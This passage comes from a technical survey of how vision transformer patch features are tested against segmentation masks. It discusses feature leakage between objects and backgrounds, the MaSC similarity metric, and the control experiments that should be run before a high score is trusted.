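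With DINOv3, the average overlap rate rose from 0.49 under late masking to 0.57 under early masking. With RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays, it rose from 0.53 to 0.62. These averages are more informative than RAD-DINO's rate for lung lesions, which fell from 0.43 to 0.36, or its rate for collapsed lungs, which rose from 0.40 to 0.90. All the rates for collapsed lungs are exact tenths, which suggests that only about ten images were involved.

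Aniraj and colleagues then trained a model in two stages. The first stage discovers parts in the whole image, and the second processes each part in isolation. The best version had an overlap rate of 0.76, compared with 0.58 for the first stage trained alone. This gain is less clear because the best version produced larger masks, and since any overlap counts, however small, larger masks are more likely to touch the outline by chance. The comparison of late and early masking doesn't have this problem because both used the same masks.

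### Useful context or faulty explanation

Context often helps to identify a part. A small patch of black could belong to a beak, a leg or a wing, and the rest of the bird shows which. Naming parts from single patches requires so much context that *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) uses this task to test how well vision-language models use context.

Shared context may also allow a model to treat the parts of an object as one thing. In *Objects as Addresses*, patches on a person's head and torso attended to the same region, and this was the best sign that they belonged to the same person. Li and colleagues would call such a link object binding, while Aniraj and colleagues would count some of the information it carries as leakage.

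The two-stage model's accuracy shows how useful this information is. The scores below are mean average precision for birds and faces, and AUC for X-rays, all in percent.

| Features used | Birds | Faces | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image, single-stage model | 34.7 | 72.0 | 87.6 |
| Isolated parts only | 34.2 | 63.5 | 81.0 |
| Both stages of the two-stage model | 36.3 | 73.9 | 88.4 |

Isolation barely lowers accuracy on birds, but lowers it by 8.5 points on faces and 6.6 on X-rays. Using both stages gives the best accuracy, at about half the speed of the single-stage model. But the combined prediction again uses information from the whole image, so the evidence for an attribute is no longer guaranteed to come from the part shown.

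If a classifier's explanation attributes its decision to a bird's beak, users will expect the decision to change when the beak does. Tomczyk and colleagues compared each part's reported contribution with the actual effect of removing it. The rank correlation between the two was 0.94 for their own classifier and at most 0.34 for existing ones. Their classifier processes each part in isolation and lets parts interact only in pairs, which it reports separately. Isolating the parts lowered its accuracy by 0.7 to 3.2 points on birds, aircraft and cars.

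Leakage of information from a bird's wing into the feature for its beak can support the claim that the two parts belong to the same bird, but it weakens the claim that the feature describes only the beak. Part masks alone can't show whether leakage has occurred, because the beak patch has the same label either way. One way to check is to change the wing's pixels, leave the beak's alone, and measure how much the beak's feature changes.

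## When objects and backgrounds are confused

In many datasets, "background" means every pixel that no annotator outlined. Two patches with this label may show different things, such as sky and a brick wall. A mask test that treats background as a single class penalises a model for giving these patches different features.

### Background as a leftover label

Suppose a picture has ten patches: four on a dog, two on grass, two on sky and two on a kite. If the masks outline only the dog, 21 pairs count as "same", 6 within the dog and 15 among the other six patches. If the masks outline all four things, only 9 pairs count as "same". The table compares a model that separates all four with one that separates only the dog from everything else.

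| Masks | Model that separates all four | Model that separates only the dog |
|---|---|---|
| Dog only | Precision 100%, recall 43% | Precision 100%, recall 100% |
| Dog, grass, sky and kite | Precision 100%, recall 100% | Precision 43%, recall 100% |

The dog-only masks rank the cruder model first.

Unlabelled objects cause a similar problem in object discovery. VOC has no class for kites, so if LOST draws a perfect box around a kite, the box counts as a failure. Methods can also treat the background as a single thing. LOST's seed rule relies on the background being large and fairly uniform, and text-based methods often use the word "background" for everything the user didn't name.

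COCO-Stuff, ADE20K and Cityscapes mostly avoid this problem by labelling grass, sky and road separately. With other datasets, a test can leave out pairs of background patches and still compare dog patches with background patches, provided the annotators marked every dog. This test can't detect whether a model confuses grass with sky, but it doesn't raise the model's score for doing so.

### Training that mixes objects with their surroundings

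Better labels don't help if an object's features also describe what is around it. *Mind Your Augmentation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traced part of this mixing to the training of models such as iBOT, whose method became a core part of DINOv2. In this training, a student network sees a partly hidden image and must match a teacher network's features for the same regions. If most of a dog is hidden, the student can only match the teacher's "dog" feature by using the lawn or the person next to the dog.

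Aniraj and colleagues describe this coupling as occurring between objects that often appear together. Qiu and colleagues attribute it to training views that share too little visible content. The two accounts are compatible, because a person holding a lead helps to predict a hidden dog only if the two often appear together.

To measure coupling, Qiu and colleagues placed an object A beside an object B of another category, hid part of A, and checked whether A's feature had moved towards B's. With $\theta$ the angle between two features, the coupling ratio is

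$$\mathrm{CR} = \frac{90^\circ - \theta(A\text{ beside }B,\;B)}{90^\circ - \theta(A\text{ alone},\;B)}$$

If the angle is 80° when A is alone and 70° when A is beside B, the ratio is 20/10 = 2. A ratio above 1 means that A's feature has picked up information from B. The ratio grew as more of A was hidden, and it averaged 1.80 for iBOT in one set of runs.

To fix this, they pasted parts of each training image onto other images and required the features of those parts to stay the same. The best version lowered the ratio to 1.16. In longer training runs, the fix also raised iBOT's average precision at detecting COCO objects from 42.3 to 45.1, so the coupling didn't seem necessary. These were small models trained only on COCO, and the size of the effect may not carry over to DINOv2 or DINOv3.

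### Background patches that describe the whole image

Information also moves from objects into the background. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found in *Vision Transformers Need Registers* that 2.37% of patch features in the giant version of DINOv2 were vectors roughly ten times the normal length. On a 37-by-37 grid, that would be about 32 patches, and nearly 5% of all pairs would include at least one of them. These outliers mostly appeared in plain areas, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours.

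Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers on single patch features to see what the outliers contained. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| What the classifier predicts | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patch's position | 41.7 | 22.8 | – |
| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Model of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |

The feature of an outlier patch in the sky contains little information about the patch's position but a lot about the aircraft. Darcet and colleagues suggest that large models learn to recognise redundant patches and reuse them to store information about the whole image. In a mask test, such a patch is still labelled "sky". Cosine similarity doesn't avoid the problem, because the feature's direction has changed as well as its length.

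They fixed this by adding registers, which the model can use for storage instead. The outliers disappeared from all three kinds of model they trained with registers. With DINOv2, LOST found a correct box in 35.3% of VOC 2007 images without registers and 55.4% with them, still below the 61.9% it reached with the original DINO. With OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, the score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. Outliers therefore explain only some of the poor results with newer models.

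Outliers now mainly affect older models. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced them to a small set of neurons and showed that registers can be added without retraining. DINOv3 trains with registers, and Siméoni and colleagues report that its feature lengths stayed stable throughout training. Its similarity maps deteriorated despite the registers. Gram anchoring restored the maps, but it does not train the model to remove any mixing of object and background that the earlier checkpoint already had.

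Removing the outliers also doesn't return information about the object to the patches that cover it. In the box test from *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, the patch most similar to the class token fell inside the object's box in 42.7% of images for a transformer trained with labels and 41.5% for one with registers. DINO, which has no outliers, reached 45.3%, while a convolutional network trained with the same method reached 71.1%.

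In the label-trained transformer, hiding the half of the image with the highest-scoring patches barely affected classification. Classification evidently didn't depend on those pixels, so the features there had probably received their information from the object.

*Beyond Resolution* (2026) provides more direct evidence from computer-generated pictures of objects. Searches using only background patches returned the right object first 58.3% of the time, compared with 79.3% for searches using patches in the object's box. Leaving out background patches near the object raised the background-only figure to 62.0%, so the object's outline can't explain the result.

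### MaSC compares the subject without its setting

Averaging features over a whole image mixes the subject with its setting, even if the individual patch features keep them separate. This matters when people evaluate image generators that place a particular subject, such as someone's dog, in new scenes. The dog should stay the same while the setting changes, so a whole-image similarity score can penalise a generator for changing the setting as the user asked.

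Bartkowiak, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *MaSC*, use a mask to separate the two. For each patch on the subject in the reference image, MaSC finds the most similar patch anywhere in the generated image, then averages these similarities:

$$\mathrm{CP} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{i\in F}\max_{j}\,\cos(r_i, g_j)$$

Here $F$ is the set of patches on the subject, $r_i$ and $g_j$ are patch features from the reference and generated images, and CP stands for concept preservation. The features come from SigLIP2, a vision-language model.

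They compared the scores with people's ratings of how well each generated image preserved its subject. Krippendorff's alpha measures the agreement, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| Method | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| People with each other | 0.658 |
| GPT-4o | 0.499 |
| MaSC | 0.471 |
| SigLIP2, whole image | 0.369 |
| DINOv3, whole image | 0.345 |
| CLIP, whole image | 0.135 |

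MaSC improves on whole-image SigLIP2 by 0.102, but this gain doesn't show how much the mask contributed. MaSC leaves out the reference background and also matches individual patches instead of comparing averages. The matching rule alone can have a large effect. When Bartkowiak and colleagues counted only patches that were each other's best match, agreement fell by 0.462, almost to zero.

The exact outline of the mask has little effect on the agreement. Most of the masks came from SAM 3, and switching to three other segmentation methods changed the agreement by at most 0.012. However, Bartkowiak and colleagues excluded images in which the subject covered less than 5% of the image, so the result doesn't cover very small subjects.

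MaSC also scores how well the setting matches the user's prompt, leaving out the subject's patches and removing the subject's name from the text. Agreement with people was 0.354, compared with 0.348 when the subject's patches stayed in, so the mask made almost no difference here.

MaSC uses late masking, so the selected features can still contain information about the lawn behind the dog. The mask also doesn't limit the search in the generated image, so the best match for a patch of brown fur could be on a brown cushion.

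### Keep the object, replace the background

A direct way to measure this mixing is to change the background and see how far the object's features move:

1. Compute the features of the patches on the object.
2. Use the mask to paste the object onto another background, at the same position and size.
3. Compute the features again and compare each patch with its earlier version.

With $x_i$ and $x_i'$ the features of patch $i$ before and after the change, and $M$ the set of patches on the object,

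$$\text{shift} = 1 - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\cos(x_i, x_i')$$

A shift of 0 means the background did not change the features' directions. Larger shifts have to be compared with a reference, such as the difference between two objects on the same background. In the invented example below, each feature combines one number for the object with one for the background.

| Comparison | Object 0.8, setting 0.6 | Object 0.6, setting 0.8 |
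|---|---|---|
| The same dog on a lawn and on a beach | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| A dog and a cat on the same lawn | 0.36 | 0.64 |

These are cosine similarities, so the dog's shift is 0.36 in the first model and 0.64 in the second. In the second model, moving the dog to a beach changes its feature more than replacing it with a cat.

Qiu and colleagues measured something close to this shift. They kept a quarter of an object and computed its average feature twice, once with the rest of the object blank and once with a random background filling the space. The average shift between the two was 0.17 for iBOT and 0.04 after they changed its training.

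They also tested whether such shifts affect recognition, classifying each object by its nearest neighbours among labelled objects. Replacing everything outside the objects' boxes lowered iBOT's accuracy from 75.2% to 45.8%. With their remedy, accuracy still fell from 78.7% to 52.1%, so most of the loss remained.

In *Object-Only Is Not Context-Free*, Meivar and Avidan (2026) ran a similar test on newer models. They filled everything outside a COCO object with grey, averaged the features inside its mask, and searched about 845,000 objects in unaltered photographs for the closest match. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the closest match had the same category as the original object.

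| Model | Original background | Grey background | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.2 | 59.3 | 67% |
| ConvNeXt-Large | 68.2 | 45.0 | 66% |
| DINOv3-Large | 79.8 | 47.8 | 60% |
| SigLIP2-Large | 81.2 | 40.7 | 50% |
| DINO-Small | 56.0 | 18.0 | 32% |

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network without attention, so attention isn't the only way for surroundings to get into an object's features. The gap between DINOv2 and DINOv3 is weak evidence about their training because the two models differ in size.

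The grey background itself causes some of the loss. In failed searches, the object's feature had moved away from its own category and towards objects on plain backgrounds. The model had mixed the grey into the feature, just as it had the original background. Only the query image had a grey background, which probably made matching even harder. Meivar and Avidan present the score as a measure of how much masking a query worsens the search, not as proof that a model can't represent an isolated object. Blurring or shuffling the background instead of filling it with grey left the ranking of the models nearly unchanged.

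Accuracy fell most for small objects. Averaged over ten models, the smallest third of objects kept 20% of their original accuracy, while the largest third kept 80%. Large objects dominate a score computed over all pairs, so that score mostly reflects the objects that depend least on their surroundings.

The choice of replacement background also matters. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted ImageNet objects onto 1,137 backgrounds, ranging from closely related to unrelated. All 35 models they tested lost accuracy as the background became less related, with total drops of about 9 to 19 percentage points. Moving a dog from a lawn to a meadow is therefore a weak test, and it is better to use several backgrounds with different degrees of relatedness.

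Bersch and colleagues measured the final classification, which can change more than the patch features do. In some of a base-size transformer's errors, many patches still indicated the right class. The shift in patch features therefore has to be measured directly, not inferred from a drop in accuracy.

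## Controls to run before accepting a high score

A high score against masks can have causes other than a shared concept, such as where photographers tend to place objects or a threshold that happens to suit the test images. The table lists seven controls that check for these causes, in the order to run them. The first four can end a test early, because a score explained by position or colour needs no further checking.

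| | Control | What it rules out | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Score the pairs using position alone | Patches matching because of where they are | Position scores nearly as well as the features |
| 2 | Compare colours, then repaint the textures | Patches matching only in colour or texture | Colour scores nearly as well, or repainting ruins the score |
| 3 | Use an untrained network of the same design | Effects of the architecture | Untrained features score nearly as well |
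| 4 | Use masks from other images | Layouts that many photographs share | The score stays well above chance |
| 5 | Choose thresholds and layers on separate images | Lucky settings | The score drops on new images |
| 6 | Score masks before and after refinement | Outlines that come from another tool | Most of the advantage appears only after refinement |
| 7 | Use a second set of annotations | One annotator's habits | The ranking of the models changes |

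### Position alone

The simplest position control ranks pairs only by the distance between their patches, which gave an AUC of 0.79 on COCO objects of one category. An AUC of 0.80 from feature similarity on such pairs would therefore be little evidence that similar features mark the same object.

A model can also encode a patch's absolute position, which the distance between patches doesn't capture. The control for this is to compute the similarities between patches of a noise image, like the one Cuttano and colleagues used to estimate positional bias, and score them against the masks of a real photograph. Any score above chance must come from position.

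Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues measured how much information about position the features contain in *What DINO saw* (2026). They trained a linear model to predict horizontal and vertical position from about 2.5% of an image's patches, then tested it on the rest. The table gives $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average position. It can fall below 0 on new patches.

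| Model | Micrographs | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-Small+ | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| DINOv2-Small | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| MAE-Base | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| DINO-Base | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| CLIP-Base | 0.12 | 0.03 | −0.06 |

The control therefore matters most for self-supervised models. A high $R^2$ shows that a trained model can predict position from the features, but position may still have little effect on cosine similarity.

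Pawlowsky and colleagues also retrained DINOv2 with a position encoding that depends only on the distance between patches, which lowered its $R^2$ on micrographs from 0.86 to −0.06. Setting the four most positional numbers in each feature to zero instead lowered $R^2$ only to 0.84. The original and retrained models produced similar-looking similarity maps on everyday photographs, but on a micrograph of a battery, the original's map varied much more across the image. Positional bias is therefore likely to distort similarity maps more on images with little variety.

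*Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on 25 vision transformers to label each patch as foreground or background. Its position baseline, called a spatial prior, is computed from masks as the fraction of training images in which each grid position is foreground. This baseline does fairly well because photographs often have the main object near the centre.

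The study compares the two using cross-entropy, a measure of error that penalises confident wrong answers most. It was about 0.420 for the prior and 0.072 for the large DINOv3's probe, so the share of the prior's error that the probe removed was

$$1 - \frac{0.072}{0.420} \approx 83\%$$

This is good evidence that the probe uses more than position. The test excluded patches that straddle an outline, which are the hardest ones.

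### Colour and texture alone

A colour baseline reruns the test with each patch's average colour in place of its feature. DINO has passed a similar control, since its features identified same-class pairs much better than a method based on colour and position did.

Repainting is a stricter control because it removes the original colours and textures but keeps the shapes. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* filled the foreground and background of each test photograph with random textures or colours, then applied the probes without retraining them. Most models still did well, and several lost no accuracy. Models trained to classify objects, except DeiT III, lost much more accuracy but still beat the spatial prior.

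Probes on early layers did better than chance on natural photographs but fell to about chance on the repainted images. They had apparently learned surface cues that often accompany a foreground object, so their score on the photographs was misleading.

Repainting each object with a single new texture can accidentally make a test easier, because texture alone then shows which patches belong together. The study found that simple methods based on texture regions did quite well for this reason, so it added images in which a straight line divides the foreground into two textures. A test of patch pairs needs the same precaution, such as painting half of a dog with stripes and the other half with dots, and using both patterns on the grass too.

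These results come from probes trained to separate foreground from background, so they don't show that raw cosine similarity would still work after repainting. This control is especially important for cosine similarity because it did best on textures in the earlier tests on named concepts.

### An untrained network

An untrained network, with the same design as the model but random weights, can still produce a plausible similarity map. A random projection roughly preserves the angles between the patches' pixel values, so patches with similar pixels get similar features. The position encoding can also make the features of neighbouring patches more similar.

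If features from an untrained model score nearly as well as those from the trained one, a high score is weak evidence of what the model has learned. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, probes on untrained versions of the models did much worse than probes on the trained ones.

The comparison is fair only if the untrained network gets the same treatment as the trained one, including its own choice of layer and threshold. The comparison is also worth repeating with several sets of random weights. When the test uses a trained probe, this control also shows how much the probe can learn from the masks without useful features.

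### Masks from another image

This control scores the similarities from one photograph against the masks of another. The masks no longer describe what the patches show, so any remaining success must come from something the photographs share. For example, masks are usually compact, and nearby patches tend to have similar features.

If the AUC is 0.85 with the correct masks and 0.72 with swapped ones, the 0.85 should be compared with 0.72 rather than with the usual chance level of 0.5. If the swapped score falls to about 0.5 once the "same" and "different" pairs are matched for distance, the compact shape of the masks probably explains why that score was above chance.

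The swapped-mask control overlaps with the position baselines, but it uses the real photograph's features, so it can also detect other regularities, such as sharp centres and blurred edges. The swapped masks should have similar sizes and numbers of objects to the originals. Otherwise the share of "same" pairs changes, which changes average precision.

### Thresholds chosen on separate images

Trying many settings on the test images and reporting the best one inflates the score. Suppose 20 settings are equally good, and chance moves each measured score independently with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best will look about 1.9 points better than it is. Real settings are usually related, which reduces the effect, but a search over layers, heads, kinds of feature and thresholds can easily involve hundreds of settings.

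One control is to choose every setting on one group of images and report the score on another. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* uses 80% of its images to train the probes, 10% to choose the layer and 10% for the final score. The split has to be by image rather than by pair, because pairs from the same image contain the same objects.

Evaluations should also report random variation between training runs. Over three runs with DINOv2, Singal's measure of merging within a class was 6.7 ± 2.5 points a quarter of the way through the network and 4.0 ± 2.1 at the last layer. These ranges overlap, so the two figures don't establish that merging decreases.

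### Refinement and the patch-size ceiling

If a method refines its masks, its evaluation should include the scores before and after refinement. For example, refinement alone raised TokenCut's score by 8.5 points on one dataset. Applying the same refinement to a position-only mask would show how much refinement can achieve without useful features.

The unrefined score has a ceiling below 1 because patches are square. Consider a 40-pixel square that spans pixels 4 to 44 in both directions, on a grid of 16-pixel patches. It touches three patches in each direction. Even a corner patch contains 12 × 12 = 144 object pixels out of 256, or 56%, so all nine patches count as object under a majority vote. The result is a 48-pixel square that contains the whole object, and

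$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{40^2}{48^2} = \frac{1600}{2304} \approx 0.69$$

A method could label every patch correctly and still score only 0.69 against the pixel mask.

The ceiling depends on the sizes of the object and the patches. The top-left corner of the square is at pixel 4 in every row of the table except the last, where enlarging the image moves it to pixel 12.

| Object | Patch size | Highest IoU by majority vote |
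|---|---|---|
| 24-pixel square | 16 | 0.56 |
| 40-pixel square | 16 | 0.69 |
| 40-pixel square | 14 | 0.75 |
| 200-pixel square | 16 | 0.92 |
| 40-pixel square, image enlarged three times | 16 | 0.87 |

DINOv2 has a 6-point advantage over DINOv3 on this object simply because its patches are smaller. Enlarging the image raises the ceiling, but tripling its width and height produces nine times as many patches.

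Methods that return whole patches have a maximum score, or ceiling, on each dataset, which can be found by converting every true mask to patches, enlarging the result to the original size, and scoring it against the original mask. If the ceiling is 0.69, a whole-patch method that scores 0.60 has made few mistakes that choosing better patches could fix. Methods that interpolate between patches or refine the outline can exceed the ceiling, but any gain above it doesn't come from labelling whole patches more accurately.

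### A second set of annotations

With two sets of masks for the same images, one can score the features against each set and the sets against each other. If two models differ by less than their scores change between annotators, their ranking is unreliable. ADE20K's annotator matched labels drawn six months earlier on only 82.4% of pixels, so differences in annotation can easily be large enough to make a ranking unreliable.

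An easier option is to ask people whether the patches in a sample of pairs lie on the same object. In Adeli and colleagues' two-dot test, students agreed with the COCO masks 90% of the time, and no student scored below 78%. The researchers had already removed photographs with inaccurate outlines or ambiguous objects, so agreement on unfiltered masks might be lower. But the students were working under time pressure, so some of their answers were probably slips.

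Some scores barely change when labels are faulty. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested this by simulating a unit, such as a single neuron, that responds perfectly to a concept, then removing half of the concept's labels at random. The table shows how far each score fell when the labels were used as ground truth, as masks are when testing pairs of patches.

| Share of examples with the concept | Fall in AUC | Fall in average precision |
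|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.026 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.003 | 0.50 |

The same arithmetic applies to pairs of patches. If annotators missed half of the "same" pairs at random, the AUC would hardly change, while average precision would fall sharply. AUC is therefore safer for comparing models on incomplete masks, but it is little help in detecting that the masks are incomplete, so it helps to report both scores.

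### A shared offset and subtracting the mean

Cosine similarity can be high simply because all of a model's features have a large component in common. Suppose each feature is a shared vector $m$ of length 3 plus an individual part of length 1, and the individual parts are perpendicular to $m$ and to each other. The similarity of any two patches is then

$$\frac{m \cdot m}{3^2 + 1^2} = \frac{9}{10} = 0.9$$

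although the patches have nothing else in common. Subtracting $m$ reduces the similarity to 0.

The usual correction subtracts the mean feature $\mu$ from both features before computing their similarity:

$$\cos(x - \mu,\; y - \mu)$$

A shared offset can also change which patch is more similar to a reference patch. In the invented example below, the mean feature is (4, 0) and the reference patch, on a dog, has the feature (4, 1).

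| Patch | Feature | Cosine before | Cosine after subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another part of the dog | (4, 3) | 0.92 | 1 |
| Grass | (4, −0.5) | 0.93 | −1 |

Before the correction, the grass is slightly more similar to the dog than the dog's own patch is. AUC would also be misleading here because the order is wrong.

Oikarinen and colleagues found a large effect of this kind when they compared scores for text descriptions of single units. Their cosine score compares a unit's activations across many images with labels marking which images contain the concept. They added 1 to every activation in a bird classifier whose units represent named concepts, then measured how well each score ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones.

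The appendix gives two different results for cosine similarity. The area under the precision-recall curve fell from 99.07% to 0.93% according to the text, but from 89.85% to 4.43% according to the table. The score collapsed in both versions, so the discrepancy doesn't change the conclusion. The constant made every unit look active on every image, so cosine similarity favoured very general concepts. Pearson correlation, which subtracts each list's mean before computing the cosine, stayed at 88.83%.

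This experiment tested single units, not pairs of patches. Cosine similarity between patches has the same weakness, because adding 1 to every unit adds the same vector to every patch feature, but the experiment doesn't show how much this would affect a mask score. Pearson correlation between two patch features isn't the right correction, because it subtracts each feature's mean across its dimensions, which removes an offset only if the offset is the same in every dimension.

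The score also depends on which images are used to compute the mean. If the mean comes from a test image that is mostly grass, it lies close to the grass features, so subtracting it leaves little of them, and what remains may be mostly noise. If the image shows only grass, the subtraction makes some patches look opposite to each other even though they all show the same thing. A mean computed from many separate images avoids this but doesn't remove any offset specific to one photograph. It is safest to report the score with and without the correction.

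### What a low score means

A low score shows that cosine similarity doesn't separate these pairs at this layer, but the features may still contain the concept. One reason is that the concept may occupy only a small part of each feature. Suppose two features have length one, and a share $s$ of each squared length describes which object the patch belongs to. Their similarity is

$$\cos(x,y) = (1-s)\,c_{\text{rest}} + s\,c_{\text{object}}$$

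where $c_{\text{object}}$ is the cosine similarity of the parts that describe the object and $c_{\text{rest}}$ that of everything else. If $s$ is 4%, changing $c_{\text{object}}$ from 1 to −1 lowers the total by only 0.08. Differences in texture, lighting or body part can easily outweigh that.

Li and colleagues found evidence of such an arrangement using four copies of a red car. The vectors their probe used to identify objects formed a separate cluster for each car, and very few directions were enough to tell the clusters apart. As in the example of heads and legs, a trained probe can give those directions more weight.

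Even a trained probe can miss information that the features contain. In *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers*, probes trained on natural photographs showed no clear preference for symmetrical regions as foreground. Probes trained directly on the symmetry images did much better, so the features contained information that separated those regions. According to the paper, a more powerful probe might also succeed where its linear ones failed. The conflicting probe results for MAE are another reason for caution.

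A concept that seems absent may still show up in other layers, in the queries or keys as well as the output features, after mean subtraction, or with a trained probe, so these are worth checking before concluding that it is absent. The masks may also be the problem, for example if the parts are thinner than a patch. If all of these checks fail to find the concept, it is less likely to be present, but it still could be.

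### What to report

A report of a mask test should state:

- the kind of sameness tested, the masks used, and the treatment of unlabelled regions and patches on outlines
- the model, its size, the layer, the kind of feature, and the image and patch sizes
- whether the test subtracted a mean or removed position, and which images supplied the correction
- how the pairs were chosen, what share of them count as "same", and whether they were matched for distance
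- the scores for position alone, colour alone, an untrained network and swapped masks, next to the main score
- which images were used to choose the thresholds, layers and heads
- the patch-size ceiling and the scores before and after refinement
- how much the score varies between images, training runs and annotators
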